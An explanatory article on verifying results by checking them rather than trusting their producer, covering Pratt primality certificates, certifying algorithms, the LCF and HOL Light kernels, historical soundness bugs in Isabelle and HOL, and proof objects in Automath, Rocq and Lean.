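# Checking outputs instead of trusting producers: proof kernels, certifying algorithms and translation validation

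## Checking an answer instead of trusting whoever produced it

People routinely rely on results they did not work out themselves, such as a theorem in a journal, the output of a tax program, or the machine instructions a compiler produces from a programmer's source text. They can trust the producer, meaning the person, program or AI system that generated the result, or they can check the result itself, so that the producer's reliability no longer matters. Since the 1970s, logicians and computer scientists have built checkers, programs that accept or reject one output at a time, for mathematical proofs, graph algorithms, logic solvers and compilers. The same methods now apply to proofs and programs written by AI systems.

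Checking a factorization can take far less work than finding one. Someone who factors 8051 by dividing it by the primes in order fails 22 times before 83 goes in exactly and leaves 97. Someone given the answer 8051 = 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, whether the sender searched, guessed or copied. The gap becomes enormous with larger numbers. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, retells how Frank Cole showed a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, disproving a conjecture two centuries old. Finding the factors had taken Cole "three years of Sundays". He convinced the audience in a few minutes, without speaking, by writing out 2⁶⁷ and then the product 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

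But the multiplication confirms only that 83 and 97 are factors. Showing that they are prime takes more evidence, since 24,153 = 249 × 97 passes the same test even though 249 is 3 × 83. For numbers as small as 83 and 97, it is enough to check that none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides them, because the next prime, 11, has a square larger than either. This method is impractical for a number with hundreds of digits.

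Pratt found short certificates that a number is prime. The certificate for 97 consists of the number 5 and the factorisation 96 = 2⁵ × 3. A checker raises 5 to the power 96, and to the powers 48 and 32, which are 96 divided by its prime factors 2 and 3. On division by 97, 5⁹⁶ leaves remainder 1, 5⁴⁸ leaves 96 and 5³² leaves 35. Since neither of thePowers 48 and 32 gives remainder 1, 5⁹⁶ is the first power of 5 that does. The first such power can be the (n − 1)th only when n is prime, so 97 is prime. The certificate for 83 is longer because 82 = 2 × 41, so it must include a certificate for 41, which in turn needs one for 5. Even so, Pratt proved that every prime p has a certificate of at most 4 log₂ p lines, and the one he prints for 474,397,531 has 23.

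### What a formal proof is

Pratt's certificates are small formal proofs. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by an inference rule. An axiom is a statement that needs no justification within the system. An inference rule allows a new statement to be added once the list contains statements of a given form.

Pratt's system for proving that numbers are prime has one axiom and two rules. Each line of a proof is either a number p, meaning that p is prime, or a triple (p, x, a), where a records progress towards that conclusion. The axiom allows any triple ending in 1. The first rule multiplies the last entry by a prime q that already has a proof, provided q divides p − 1 and x raised to (p − 1)/q does not leave remainder 1 when divided by p. The second rule allows the line "p" once the last entry is p − 1, provided x raised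 to p − 1 does leave remainder 1. A proof that 5 is prime starts with (5, 2, 1). The first rule, with q = 2, then gives (5, 2, 2) and (5, 2, 4), because 2 has a two-line proof, 2 divides 4, and 2² leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5. Since 2⁴ = 16 leaves remainder 1, the second rule gives the last line, 5.

A short program can check such a list using arithmetic and pattern matching. Pratt proved, in ordinary mathematical prose, that no list obeying the rules can end in a composite number. Wimmer and Noschinski (2013) proved it again in Isabelle in *Pratt's Primality Certificates*, and a 2024 update of their work verifies primes from two published cryptographic standards.

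Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program in which people state definitions and theorems in a formal language and build formal proofs. The user typically lays out the main steps, and automatic procedures fill the gaps. The resulting proofs can be huge, and hardly anyone reads them. *Formal proof and trust* describes them as documents that machines both produce and check. The checker can still be small. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's explanation that it only has to check whether a proof of perhaps several megabytes follows a small number of logical rules.

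### Testing, proving and checking

Testing, which means running a program on inputs with known answers and comparing the results, is the most common of three ways to gain confidence in a program's output. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, repeat the standard objection that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. They add the less familiar objection that there may be few inputs with known answers for a program that is the first of its kind or much faster than its predecessors. Widely used software does give wrong answers to easy questions. Mehlhorn (2014), in a lecture also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, shows that Mathematica 4.2 returned 2 when asked to minimise x under the contradictory conditions x = 1 and x = 2. Substituting 2 into both equations would have exposed the error.

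A much stronger approach is to prove, before the program runs, that it gives a correct output for every input. This is hard because, as McConnell and colleagues note, the proof strictly has to cover the processor, the operating system and the compiler too. It also requires a programming language with a formally defined meaning, which C, C++ and Java lacked at the time of their paper. In *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic*, Chihani, Miller and Renaud doubt that proving whole theorem provers correct is even desirable, because provers keep evolving and contain experimental parts whose correctness nobody has established.

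They recommend checking each output instead. The producer can then be as complicated, secret or changeable as its makers like. Someone can still prove the checker correct, which is usually a smaller task than proving the producer correct because the checker is a far simpler program.

### The general form of the guarantee

Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, set out the logic of checking for programs that output evidence along with their answers. In slightly different notation, a checker C is sound if the following holds for every x, y and w:

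> If φ(x) holds and C accepts (x, y, w), then ψ(x, y) holds.

In the factoring example, the input x is 8051. The precondition φ(x) is what an input must satisfy for the question to make sense, here that x is a whole number greater than 1. The output y is the list 83, 97. The postcondition ψ(x, y) is the claim about that output, here that every number in the list is prime and that their product is x. The witness w, or certificate, is extra data that lets C confirm the claim, here Pratt's certificates for 83 and 97. If ψ claimed only that the product of the list is x, w could be empty. Together φ and ψ form the specification, the precise statement of what a correct output must satisfy.

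Soundness depends on a fact about mathematics and a fact about code. Alkassar and colleagues illustrate this with the greatest common divisor of two nonnegative integers a and b, not both zero. The producer outputs a number g and, as witness, integers s and t. The checker tests that g divides a and b and that g = s·a + t·b. For 84 and 30, the output 6 with s = −1 and t = 3 passes. The mathematical fact is that any g that passes this test is the greatest common divisor. Any number that divides both a and b also divides s·a + t·b, which is g, so no common divisor can be larger than g. Witnesses for graph algorithms rest on similar theorems, some of them much harder. The fact about code is that the program C carries out the test correctly.

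When φ(x) is false, the formula guarantees nothing, and a correct producer and checker can agree on a false answer. Binary search, one of the examples in McConnell and colleagues, looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. As witness for the answer "absent", it outputs the position of two neighbours, one smaller and one larger than the number. On the unsorted list 7, 2, 3, 9, a search for 7 ends between 3 and 9 with the answer "absent", and the checker accepts because 3 < 7 < 9. The fault lies with whoever supplied the unsorted list. Checking the order first would mean reading the whole list, which binary search is meant to avoid.

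The formula also doesn't guarantee that the producer will ever supply a triple that C accepts. Alkassar and colleagues deliberately leave that unproved, so the producer may be wrong or fail on some inputs, leaving the user without an answer. But if C is sound and φ(x) holds, the producer's failure cannot make C accept a false answer. This is true even if the failure is malicious. McConnell and colleagues point out that if somebody has tampered with the program and its output still passes, the user still has a correct result. The checker must work from the original input, because otherwise a program could alter x and have a correct answer to a different question accepted.

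Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Leroy makes the same point about compilers in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, noting that one that reports an error for every source program, "although useless", meets the formal definition of a verified compiler. People find out whether a system gives answers often enough to be worth using by running it.

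Acceptance is also only a per-run guarantee. Once C has accepted the factors of 8051, the user knows that they are right, but not whether the same program will factor 8053 correctly. A proof that the program is correct would have covered both numbers in advance, whereas the user of a checker has to check every answer.

### Four questions for every case

Much of what matters about a particular checker lies outside the formula. Four questions bring it out:

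1. What exactly does acceptance assert?
2. Who wrote the specification?
3. What is in the trusted base?
4. What happens on rejection?

A checker's acceptance often establishes less than people assume. Chihani and colleagues built a checker that takes proofs in several styles, including resolution refutations, which prove a formula by combining clauses until a contradiction appears. When their checker accepts a document as a resolution refutation, the formula is a theorem, but the document may not be a proper resolution refutation, because the checker also allows some steps that are logically sound but fall outside the official definition. For a compiler, acceptance typically means refinement, that the compiled program does nothing the source program does not allow. This check does not catch mistakes in the source program itself.

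No checker can tell whether a specification expresses what somebody had in mind. McConnell and colleagues mention a common pitfall with sorting. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the empty list is a correct answer to every sorting problem. The specification must also require that the output contain the same elements as the input. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, splits belief in a formal proof into two parts. A machine can check whether the file is a derivation in the stated formal system. Whether the theorem it proves is the one people claim it is remains an informal question, which a person has to answer by reading the formal statement, the outstanding assumptions and all the definitions on which the statement depends. That person does not need to read the lemmas or the proof itself. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on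 formal methods as a way of overseeing AI, divides the work the same way after OpenAI's announcement in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. It argues that as models' arguments exceed what experts can review informally, the part that "still has to be human" is checking that the formal statement is the intended theorem.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for acceptance to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the specification, the checker, the logic or mathematics behind the checker, and the compiler, operating system and hardware used to compile and run it, but not the producer. Pollack adds the software that reads the proof file and displays the theorem, which people tend to forget. If the formula on the screen differs from the one in memory, the check is worthless to the person looking at the screen. The part of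 the trusted base written specially for the purpose can be small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proving machine-language programs safe in which the logic, the definition of safety and the checker total less than 2,700 lines of code.

Even a small checker can contain bugs. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to prove the correctness of a one-page checker from a widely used library, they found that it omitted one of the conditions it was supposed to test. Pollack suggests repeating a check on different machines with different compilers, which guards against faults in the machines and compilers, but a bug in the checker itself will recur on every machine. Guarding against that requires a proof about the checker or a second, independently written checker. The developers of Lean (2026), a proof assistant and programming language, use independent checkers and encourage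 outsiders to write more, because disagreements between checkers expose bugs.

Rejection carries much less information than acceptance, because the output may be false, or it may be true and come with a bad witness. For example, 97 is prime, but a certificate for it that uses 2 instead of 5 fails because 2⁴⁸ already leaves remainder 1 when divided by 97. For compilers, whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, so Leroy concludes that a checker for compiled code must sometimes reject correct code. When the checker rejects, the compiler usually stops and delivers nothing. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of lecture slides, recommends this but adds that "we must hope it seldom fail-stops".

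## How Edinburgh LCF and HOL Light let only a kernel make theorems

Robin Milner wrote a proof checker at Stanford in 1972 and named it LCF, after the Logic for Computable Functions, which Dana Scott had devised for reasoning about programs. A user typed in a goal and then commands that broke it into smaller goals, until the system could settle each one directly. Every command added steps to a proof stored in memory, and large proofs filled the memory. The laboratory's PDP-10 computer had about 1 MB, which Gordon (2015), in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*, puts at less than a thousandth of a typical 2014 smartphone's memory. Users also could not add their own commands, and they had to trust that the built-in ones broke up goals correctly.

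After moving to Edinburgh in 1973, Milner designed a successor to Stanford LCF that keeps theorems but discards their proofs. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the rest. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, dates the announcement of Edinburgh LCF to 1975 and its manual to 1979. Once its proof is discarded, a theorem in memory is just a formula, so something has to ensure that it was proved. The term "LCF-style" now refers to the way Edinburgh LCF did this, and Paulson notes that Stanford LCF, despite its name, was not an LCF-style system.

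### The abstract type of theorems

Milner and his colleagues designed a programming language, ML, for the purpose. Every value in ML has a type, such as "integer" or "list of formulas", and a type checker rejects programs that use a value where its type does not fit. A programmer can make a type abstract by defining it inside a module, so that only code in that module can construct values of the type. Milner made "theorem" an abstract type called `thm`.

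A theorem contains a list of assumptions and a conclusion. A goal, meaning a statement that somebody hopes to prove, contains the same data, and anyone can write one down. But a program can get a value of type `thm` only by calling one of the functions that the module makes available, each of which implements an axiom or an inference rule. The function for a rule takes existing theorems, checks that they have the form the rule requires, and returns a new theorem. A programmer outside the module can write a pair with no assumptions and the conclusion 0 = 1, but the pair has the type of a goal, so the type checker rejects any program that uses it as a theorem. Every theorem in memory is therefore either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier theorems, and the sequence of calls that led to it amounts to a formal proof. The module is the kernel, the only part of a proof assistant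 that determines what counts as a theorem.

Code outside the kernel can search for proofs by any method. Milner called such programs tactics. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals and a second function, the validation. The validation turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. For the goal "A and B", a tactic might return the subgoals A and B and a validation that applies the rule for "and". If the tactic mistakenly omits B, the user proves only A, and the validation fails because the rule also requires a theorem for B. Paulson writes in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (2012) that an invalid tactic leaves soundness intact but "wastes your time".

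In the previous section's terms, the tactics are the producer, the kernel is the checker and the sequence of rule calls is the witness. The kernel checks each step as it happens and keeps only the result.

### HOL Light's kernel

John Harrison's HOL Light, a small descendant of Edinburgh LCF, is written in OCaml, a dialect of ML. It uses higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for functions and properties as well as objects. Intel has used HOL Light to verify algorithms for floating-point division and square roots. Together with Isabelle, it checked Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, which 12 referees had been unable to check fully.

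The kernel is a single file. The copy packaged by the Debian Linux distribution, *fusion.ml* (2012), has 671 lines, including comments. Its public interface declares the theorem type only as `type thm`. The definition needed to build a theorem, `type thm = Sequent of (term list * term)`, is inside the module, where other code can't use it.

Harrison's *HOL Light* lists ten primitive inference rules. In the table, Γ ⊢ p means that p follows from the assumptions in the set Γ, and ⊢ p means that p follows without any assumptions. The notation λx. t means the function that takes x to t. A variable is free in a formula if no λ or quantifier, such as "for all", binds it.

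| Rule | Given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | a term t | ⊢ t = t |
| TRANS | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u |
| MK_COMB | Γ ⊢ f = g and Δ ⊢ a = b | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ f a = g b |
| ABS | Γ ⊢ s = t, with x not free in Γ | Γ ⊢ (λx. s) = (λx. t) |
| BETA | a term (λx. t) x | ⊢ (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | a formula p | {p} ⊢ p |
| EQ_MP | Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q | (Γ − {q}) ∪ (Δ − {p}) ⊢ p = q |
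| INST | a theorem containing variables | the theorem with terms in their place |
| INST_TYPE | a theorem containing type variables | the theorem with types in their place |

The table has no rules for "and", "not" or "for all", because HOL Light defines them all from equality. The constant T, for truth, abbreviates the equation (λp. p) = (λp. p), and "P holds of everything" abbreviates P = (λx. T). Harrison then adds three axioms. The first identifies the function λx. t x with t itself. The second supplies an operator that picks an object with a given property whenever one exists. The third implies that an infinite type exists. Two further kernel functions introduce definitions of new constants and new types. The system's method is to define new objects rather than postulate them, so users have to construct the real numbers, for example, from what already exists.

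### Turning an equation round

The table has no rule for getting b = a from a = b, so this step must be derived. The derivation depends on how HOL Light stores equations. It stores a = b as ((=) a) b, where applying (=) to a gives the function "equals a", and applying that function to b gives the formula.

1. ⊢ a = b is the theorem to start from.
2. REFL, given the term (=), returns ⊢ (=) = (=).
3. MK_COMB, given lines 2 and 1, returns ⊢ (=) a = (=) b. The functions "equals a" and "equals b" are the same.
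4. REFL, given a, returns ⊢ a = a.
5. MK_COMB, given lines 3 and 4, returns ⊢ (a = a) = (b = a).
6. EQ_MP, given lines 5 and 4, returns ⊢ b = a.

The kernel checks at each call of MK_COMB that both theorems are equations and that the function accepts arguments of the right type. EQ_MP checks that the left side of line 5 matches line 4, ignoring differences in the names of bound variables.

A programmer who packages these calls as a new rule might get them wrong. Suppose line 4 uses b in place of a. Line 4 is then ⊢ b = b and line 5 is ⊢ (a = b) = (b = b). EQ_MP compares a = b with b = b and stops with an error because they differ. If the programmer has also passed line 1 to EQ_MP instead of line 4, the call succeeds and returns ⊢ b = b, which is true but not the intended theorem. Harrison says that a bug in his rule for real arithmetic, which takes up several dozen pages of code, would likewise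 raise an exception or possibly return a different true theorem. A simple test on the result guards against the second outcome.

### What the type guarantees

A value of type `thm` guarantees that a series of kernel calls derived its conclusion from its assumptions. But a user can conclude that the formula on the screen is true only if the axioms and the rules for definitions are consistent, the kernel's code implements the logic correctly, OCaml protects the abstract type, and the parser and printer show the formula that is actually in memory.

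A HOL Light user can turn any formula into a theorem without proof by calling the kernel function `new_axiom`. The function also adds the formula to a list, so that readers can look up what has been assumed. Isabelle similarly accepts theorems from trusted outside programs, called oracles. According to Paulson's 2012 slides, normal proofs never use oracles, and Isabelle tracks which theorems depend on one.

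The other assumptions depend on the developers, who have often made mistakes. According to *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), virtually all theorem provers, including HOL Light and Isabelle, have been unsound in some earlier version.

### Definitions that contradicted themselves

HOL, the system that Mike Gordon derived from LCF and that HOL Light simplifies, at first allowed any definition of the form c = t, where c is a new name and t is a term without free variables. Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that this seemingly safe rule allowed contradictions, because t could contain a type variable, a placeholder for any type. For example, let c abbreviate "any two things of type α are equal". This statement is true if α has one member, and false if α is the type of truth values, which has two. But c is a single truth value that doesn't depend on α, so substituting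 first one type and then the other proves c both true and false.

The developers repaired HOL by adding conditions to the definition rules, and Andrew Pitts wrote informal proofs that the amended rules could not introduce a contradiction. HOL Light's kernel enforces one such condition by rejecting a definition if the right-hand side contains a type variable that is missing from the type of the new constant.

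Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle for higher-order logic, has had more trouble because it allows overloading, in which one constant has separate definitions for separate types. Kunčar and Popescu (2019) recount the history in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*. Steven Obua found that Isabelle2005 left overloaded definitions almost completely unchecked. It accepted a constant whose value on a list was defined as the negation of its value on a certain pair, while its value on that pair was defined as its value on the list. Isabelle2007 therefore added a kernel test to check that chains of definitions end, but the test ignored types when following constants from one definition to the next.

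In 2014 Kunčar and Popescu found a circular definition that involves a type. They declare a truth value c without defining it, then define a type τ whose members are True and c, and finally define c as the statement that τ has more than one member. If c is true, then True is the only member of τ, so c is false. If c is false, then τ has two members, so c is true. Isabelle accepted the definitions and a short proof of False, from which every other statement follows.

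Their repair makes the test track types as well as constants. The patch's web page, also titled *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, reports no observable slowdown in building the whole Isabelle distribution and its archive of proofs. Isabelle2016 included a version of the patch, and Popescu later confirmed on the Isabelle mailing list that this release rejects the circular example. He and Kunčar also proved that definitions cannot introduce a contradiction if they do not overlap and all their chains end.

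Kunčar had published a separate proof that the test for endless chains was correct. In *A Verified Cyclicity Checker*, Gengelbach and Åman Pohjola (2022) formalised the theory in another HOL system and found that one of his lemmas was false. According to the lemma, substituting for a type variable always makes a type larger, unless the substitution changes nothing. But replacing α with β turns the function type α → β into β → β, which is the same size. The test could still be correct, but the proof no longer showed that it was. Gengelbach and Åman Pohjola wrote a new test and verified it by machine.

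### Ways around the rules

In January 2012, a user named Schmalz asked the Isabelle mailing list how far users could rely on Isabelle's soundness. Mark Adams, author of the HOL Zero system, answered with a list of weak points in LCF-style provers. One is that kernel code can be wrong, commonly in how it handles substitution. He said that most HOL systems, perhaps all, have had problems with substitution at some stage. For example, the statement "some y differs from x" is true in any type with at least two members, but carelessly replacing x with y gives "some y differs from y", which is false. HOL Light's kernel avoids this by renaming the first y to y′ before it substitutes.

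People have to read the kernel to find such errors, so its size matters. Adams counted about 500 lines in HOL Light's kernel, compared with a few thousand in most other LCF-style systems. Harrison kept it short partly by leaving out rules that users can derive from the others, though he included one derivable rule, TRANS, for speed.

Even with a perfect kernel, a system can accept false theorems if its programming language lets code bypass the kernel. Adams claimed that he could prove false in HOL Light with about five lines of code and leave no trace in the system's records. He named two OCaml features that cause trouble: `Obj.magic`, which makes the type checker treat a value as having any type the programmer likes, and strings, which programs could at that time overwrite in place. HOL Light stores the names of constants as strings, so a program could in principle turn the theorem ⊢ T into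 ⊢ F by overwriting one letter. The installation notes for HOL Light now express a preference for an OCaml setting that prevents such overwriting, and warn that one optional way of compiling the system adds another script to the trusted base.

Harrison has used HOL Light to prove that its own logic, excluding the definition rules, is sound and that the kernel's OCaml code is correct. He had to either drop the axiom of infinity from the logic he was studying or add a stronger axiom to the system he used for the proof. Adams pointed out that this addresses only the risk of errors in the kernel, not leaks in the language or misleading output.

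A theorem prover can display misleading output even when its kernel has no flaw. Schmalz noted that nothing prevents a user from configuring Isabelle's parser to read "False" as "True". Printers can also mislead by accident, such as by leaving out types so that two different variables look alike. Adams believed in 2012 that every HOL system except his own still had known weaknesses of this kind. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes a verified system whose correctness theorem covers only what the kernel prints on its own channel.

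### How much soundness bugs matter

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied to Schmalz that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs" in a theorem prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. His main example, in his 2022 essay, is computer security, where he complains that researchers often formally model a protocol in a dubious way that favours the result they want, whether a proof of correctness or a supposed attack. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem is about a protocol that nobody uses.

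Known bugs give his view some support. The definitions of c and τ are contrived, and someone doing ordinary mathematics would be unlikely to write them by accident. Kunčar and Popescu mention a flaw in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, that made it inconsistent once a user added a certain axiom. Users and developers missed it for 17 years. That suggests people rarely run into such contradictions in honest work, but also that years of heavy use are a weak test of soundness.

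Adams accepted that there were bigger worries, but expected companies to outsource proofs to contractors, some of whom would be tempted to exploit soundness bugs. In 2022, Paulson considered a similar case, in which a contractor cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with the display of formulas. He thinks that designing proof assistants against such people "smacks of paranoia". He and Adams disagree about which producers a proof assistant should guard against. Paulson's experience comes mostly from people who wanted their theorems to be true, so it is weak evidence about a producer that gains whenever a proof is accepted, whether or not the theorem is true.

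Gordon reports that a proof method is usually harder to program when it has to go through the kernel, and that the result is sometimes slow. PVS, a rival system from the early 1990s, instead had powerful proof procedures built into the prover and required less work from its users. Kunčar and Popescu call it folklore that early versions of PVS allowed various proofs of False.

### What goes missing with the proof

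An LCF-style system produces nothing that a sceptic could check with a different program. As Paulson puts it, the sceptic has to trust the kernel. Anyone can rerun the user's script of tactics, but the run depends on the same kernel and repeats any error in it.

The guarantee also lasts only as long as the session. A theorem written to a file is ordinary text, which anybody can edit. A system that reads it back as a theorem must either trust the file, a kind of import that Adams lists as a back door, or rerun the whole proof. After a developer fixes a kernel bug, someone must also rerun every script to find out which old theorems still hold.

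Users who want a record of their proofs can use a version of HOL Light that keeps one. Adams recommends exporting this record to a second system if anyone suspects that a script has tampered with the first, though he warns that the second system's printer may have the same weakness. Memory use is still a reason to leave recording off. Paulson wrote in 2022 that proofs had grown as fast as computers and that he could still run out of space on a 32 GB machine. He would rather use the memory to run six automatic provers at once to help find proofs. Rocq and Lean, by contrast, are designed to build a complete proof object for every theorem.

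## How Automath, Rocq and Lean keep proofs that another program can recheck

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started the Automath project in Eindhoven in the late 1960s. Automath was a language for writing mathematics in enough detail for a computer to check. An Automath text contained the whole proof, so anyone who doubted a result could write their own checker and run it on the same text. In the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Foundations of Analysis* into Automath.

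Henk Barendregt named this requirement the de Bruijn criterion in 1997. pqnelson's *On Kernel Size* quotes him asking for public proof objects that "a reasonably simple proof-checker" can verify, and for a checker that people can verify "by hand".

A checker is small enough for this purpose if a person can read and understand it. Pollack wants the checker, together with the rules of its logic and its programming language, to be no longer and no harder to read than a conventional proof. J Moore, co-author of the prover NQTHM, once remarked that for years the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe those results would have done better to read the proofs.

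Independence means that someone who completely distrusts the supplied proof can write the checker. As Paulson puts it, they then have to trust only their own system and the logic. The Rocq manual uses "de Bruijn criterion" more loosely, to mean keeping a small trusted kernel separate from the tactics. Edinburgh LCF would pass that looser test, although it leaves nothing for an outsider to check. Pollack also rejects a proposal to have proof tools cryptographically sign the theorems they have checked, under which the recipient would again have to trust the producer.

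### Proofs as typed terms

Automath, Rocq and Lean treat each proposition as a separate type, unlike LCF-style systems, where all theorems share one abstract type. In these three systems, a proof of a proposition is a term, or expression, of its type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "every number n has property P" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof that n has P, so the type of the result depends on the input. If the logic is consistent, the type for a false proposition has no terms.

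Checking a proof is therefore type checking. The checker works out the type of the term and compares it with the proposition that the term is supposed to prove. For "A and B implies B and A", written A ∧ B → B ∧ A, a suitable term is

> λp : A ∧ B. (p.2, p.1)

This is the function that takes a pair p and returns its two members in the opposite order. The checker works outwards from the smallest parts:

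1. p has type A ∧ B, because the λ declares it so.
2. p.2 has type B, because it is the second member of a pair of type A ∧ B.
3. p.1 has type A, because it is the first member of the same pair.
4. (p.2, p.1) has type B ∧ A, by lines 2 and 3.
5. The whole term has type A ∧ B → B ∧ A, because it takes an input of type A ∧ B and returns a result of type B ∧ A.

Line 5 matches the claimed theorem, so the checker accepts the term. If the writer forgets the swap and supplies (p.1, p.2), line 4 gives A ∧ B instead. The term then proves "A and B implies A and B", which is true but isn't the claimed theorem, so the checker rejects it.

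Few people write long terms by hand. In Rocq, tactics build the term piece by piece while the user works, and the kernel checks the finished term. A faulty tactic is therefore no more dangerous than in an LCF-style system.

### Why the checker has to compute

The basic proof of an equation is `refl`, which gives a proof of x = x for any x. Applied to 4, it gives a term of type 4 = 4. To accept this term as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, the checker also needs the conversion rule. *Small, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (Färber, 2021) states this rule for a small language of typed terms: a term of type A also has type B if A and B reduce to a common expression.

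Rocq and Lean define the natural numbers from 0 and a successor function S, so that 2 is S(S(0)). Addition can follow two equations, m + 0 = m and m + S(n) = S(m + n). The checker then calculates

> 2 + S(S(0)) → S(2 + S(0)) → S(S(2 + 0)) → S(S(2))

and S(S(2)) is 4. The two types agree, and the checker accepts `refl` applied to 4 as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

None of this calculation is in the proof object. Pollack describes such terms as derivations with the conversion steps left out, which the checker must reconstruct. This keeps proofs short but can make them impossible to check in practice. His example uses the Ackermann function, ack, whose values soon become too large for any computer to write down. A checker that tries to confirm ack(100) − ack(100) = 0 by calculating both terms will never finish, although n − n = 0 is easy to prove for every n. The producer can record the conversion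 steps between the two types so that the checker only has to follow them, but Pollack warns that the record may be too big.

For Lean, no algorithm can settle every question of this kind. Broekhoff (2025), in *Don't trust, verify*, a set of seminar slides on Mario Carneiro's studies of Lean, builds an expression that reduces to a fixed value exactly when a chosen computer program halts. The construction needs a contradictory assumption, but a checker has to handle those too, since proofs by contradiction use them. Lean's kernel therefore uses an incomplete test, which can find that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. The kernel then rejects a valid proof, but this doesn't make it accept an invalid one, and the user can sometimes get the proof accepted by mentioning b explicitly.

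### What makes real kernels large

The five-line check above needs very little code. Most of a real kernel deals with the definitions that users want to make.

If a kernel checked only the types of recursive definitions, a user could prove any proposition P by defining a proof f with the equation f = f, because both sides would have type P. Rocq's kernel therefore also tests whether recursive definitions terminate. Lean's kernel instead supplies a fixed recursion principle for each type of data, and software outside the kernel translates users' recursive definitions into uses of that principle.

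Kernels must also check type declarations. Users declare an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members, as 0 and S build the natural numbers. Suppose someone declares a type T whose members each contain a function from T to False. Given any member t, applying the function it contains to t itself yields a proof of False. This defines a function f from T to False, so f can be used to build a new member of T, and applying f to that member proves False without any assumptions. To prevent this, kernels restrict where T may appear in its own declaration. Lean 4's kernel also handles nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees, and these complicate the theory considerably.

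Making arithmetic fast takes extra code. In the official definition, one million is 0 with a million S's in front. Pollack suggests keeping that definition but calculating with ordinary digits, after proving inside the system that elementary-school methods are correct. Lean 4's developers instead put fast arithmetic on large numbers into the kernel. Carneiro, on a page that Broekhoff reproduces, lists this among several additions made for performance and says that some soundness bugs came with them.

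Published kernel sizes are hard to compare because people count differently. Wiedijk (2011), in *Stateless HOL*, counts 394 lines in HOL Light's kernel file, excluding blank lines and comments. Mark Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, counts 900 for the same system because he includes other files that the kernel needs. Dvořák (2025), in *Trusted codebase size*, asked on a users' forum for a concrete number for Lean, after claiming for years that its core was small. Floris van Doorn replied with rough figures and warned that some might be wrong.

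| Program | Lines of code | Date and method |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq's kernel, version 8.4 (then called Coq) | about 11,500 of OCaml and 1,600 of C | Adams, 2016: the kernel folder and the library files it uses, without blank lines, comments or module interfaces |
| Lean 4's kernel | about 20,000 | Van Doorn, February 2025: an estimate with no stated method |
| nanoda, an independent checker for Lean | about 6,000 to 8,000 | Van Doorn, February 2025: an estimate that includes code for displaying formulas |

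Adams measured Rocq's kernel at nearly 15 times the size of HOL Light's, and he adds that very few people fully understood it. Rocq and Lean thus meet Barendregt's demand for public proof objects much better than his demand for a checker that people can verify by hand. Van Doorn thinks nobody tried to make Lean's kernel as small as possible, and he points out that a checker could be smaller than nanoda if it left out the display code.

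### Keeping proofs compared with discarding them

HOL Light keeps a theorem in memory as a statement, without its proof or the definitions of the constants in it. In Wiedijk's example, a user defines X as 0 and obtains the theorem X = 0. If the system let the user undo that definition and define X as 1, the user would also have X = 1, and the two theorems would give 0 = 1. The kernel can't retract the first theorem, so HOL Light forbids the change, and a user who wants a different definition usually reloads the whole development. Wiedijk's modified kernel solves this by making the definition part of the constant's name, so the two X's are different constants. It runs at about 85% of the original's speed.

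Rocq's kernel instead takes a term and an environment, which contains all the definitions and theorems so far, and returns a larger environment. Going back to an earlier environment removes the later definitions and the theorems that depend on them.

The larger difference is that any program that implements the same logic can recheck a proof object after the session ends, even years later on another machine, while an LCF-style script has to run again in the system its author used. Rocq can write out its proof objects for a separate checker called coqchk. Lean has the checkers nanoda and Carneiro's Lean4Lean. Lean4Lean can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Coqchk comes from Rocq's developers, and Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean, so both are less independent than a checker written by an outsider in another language.

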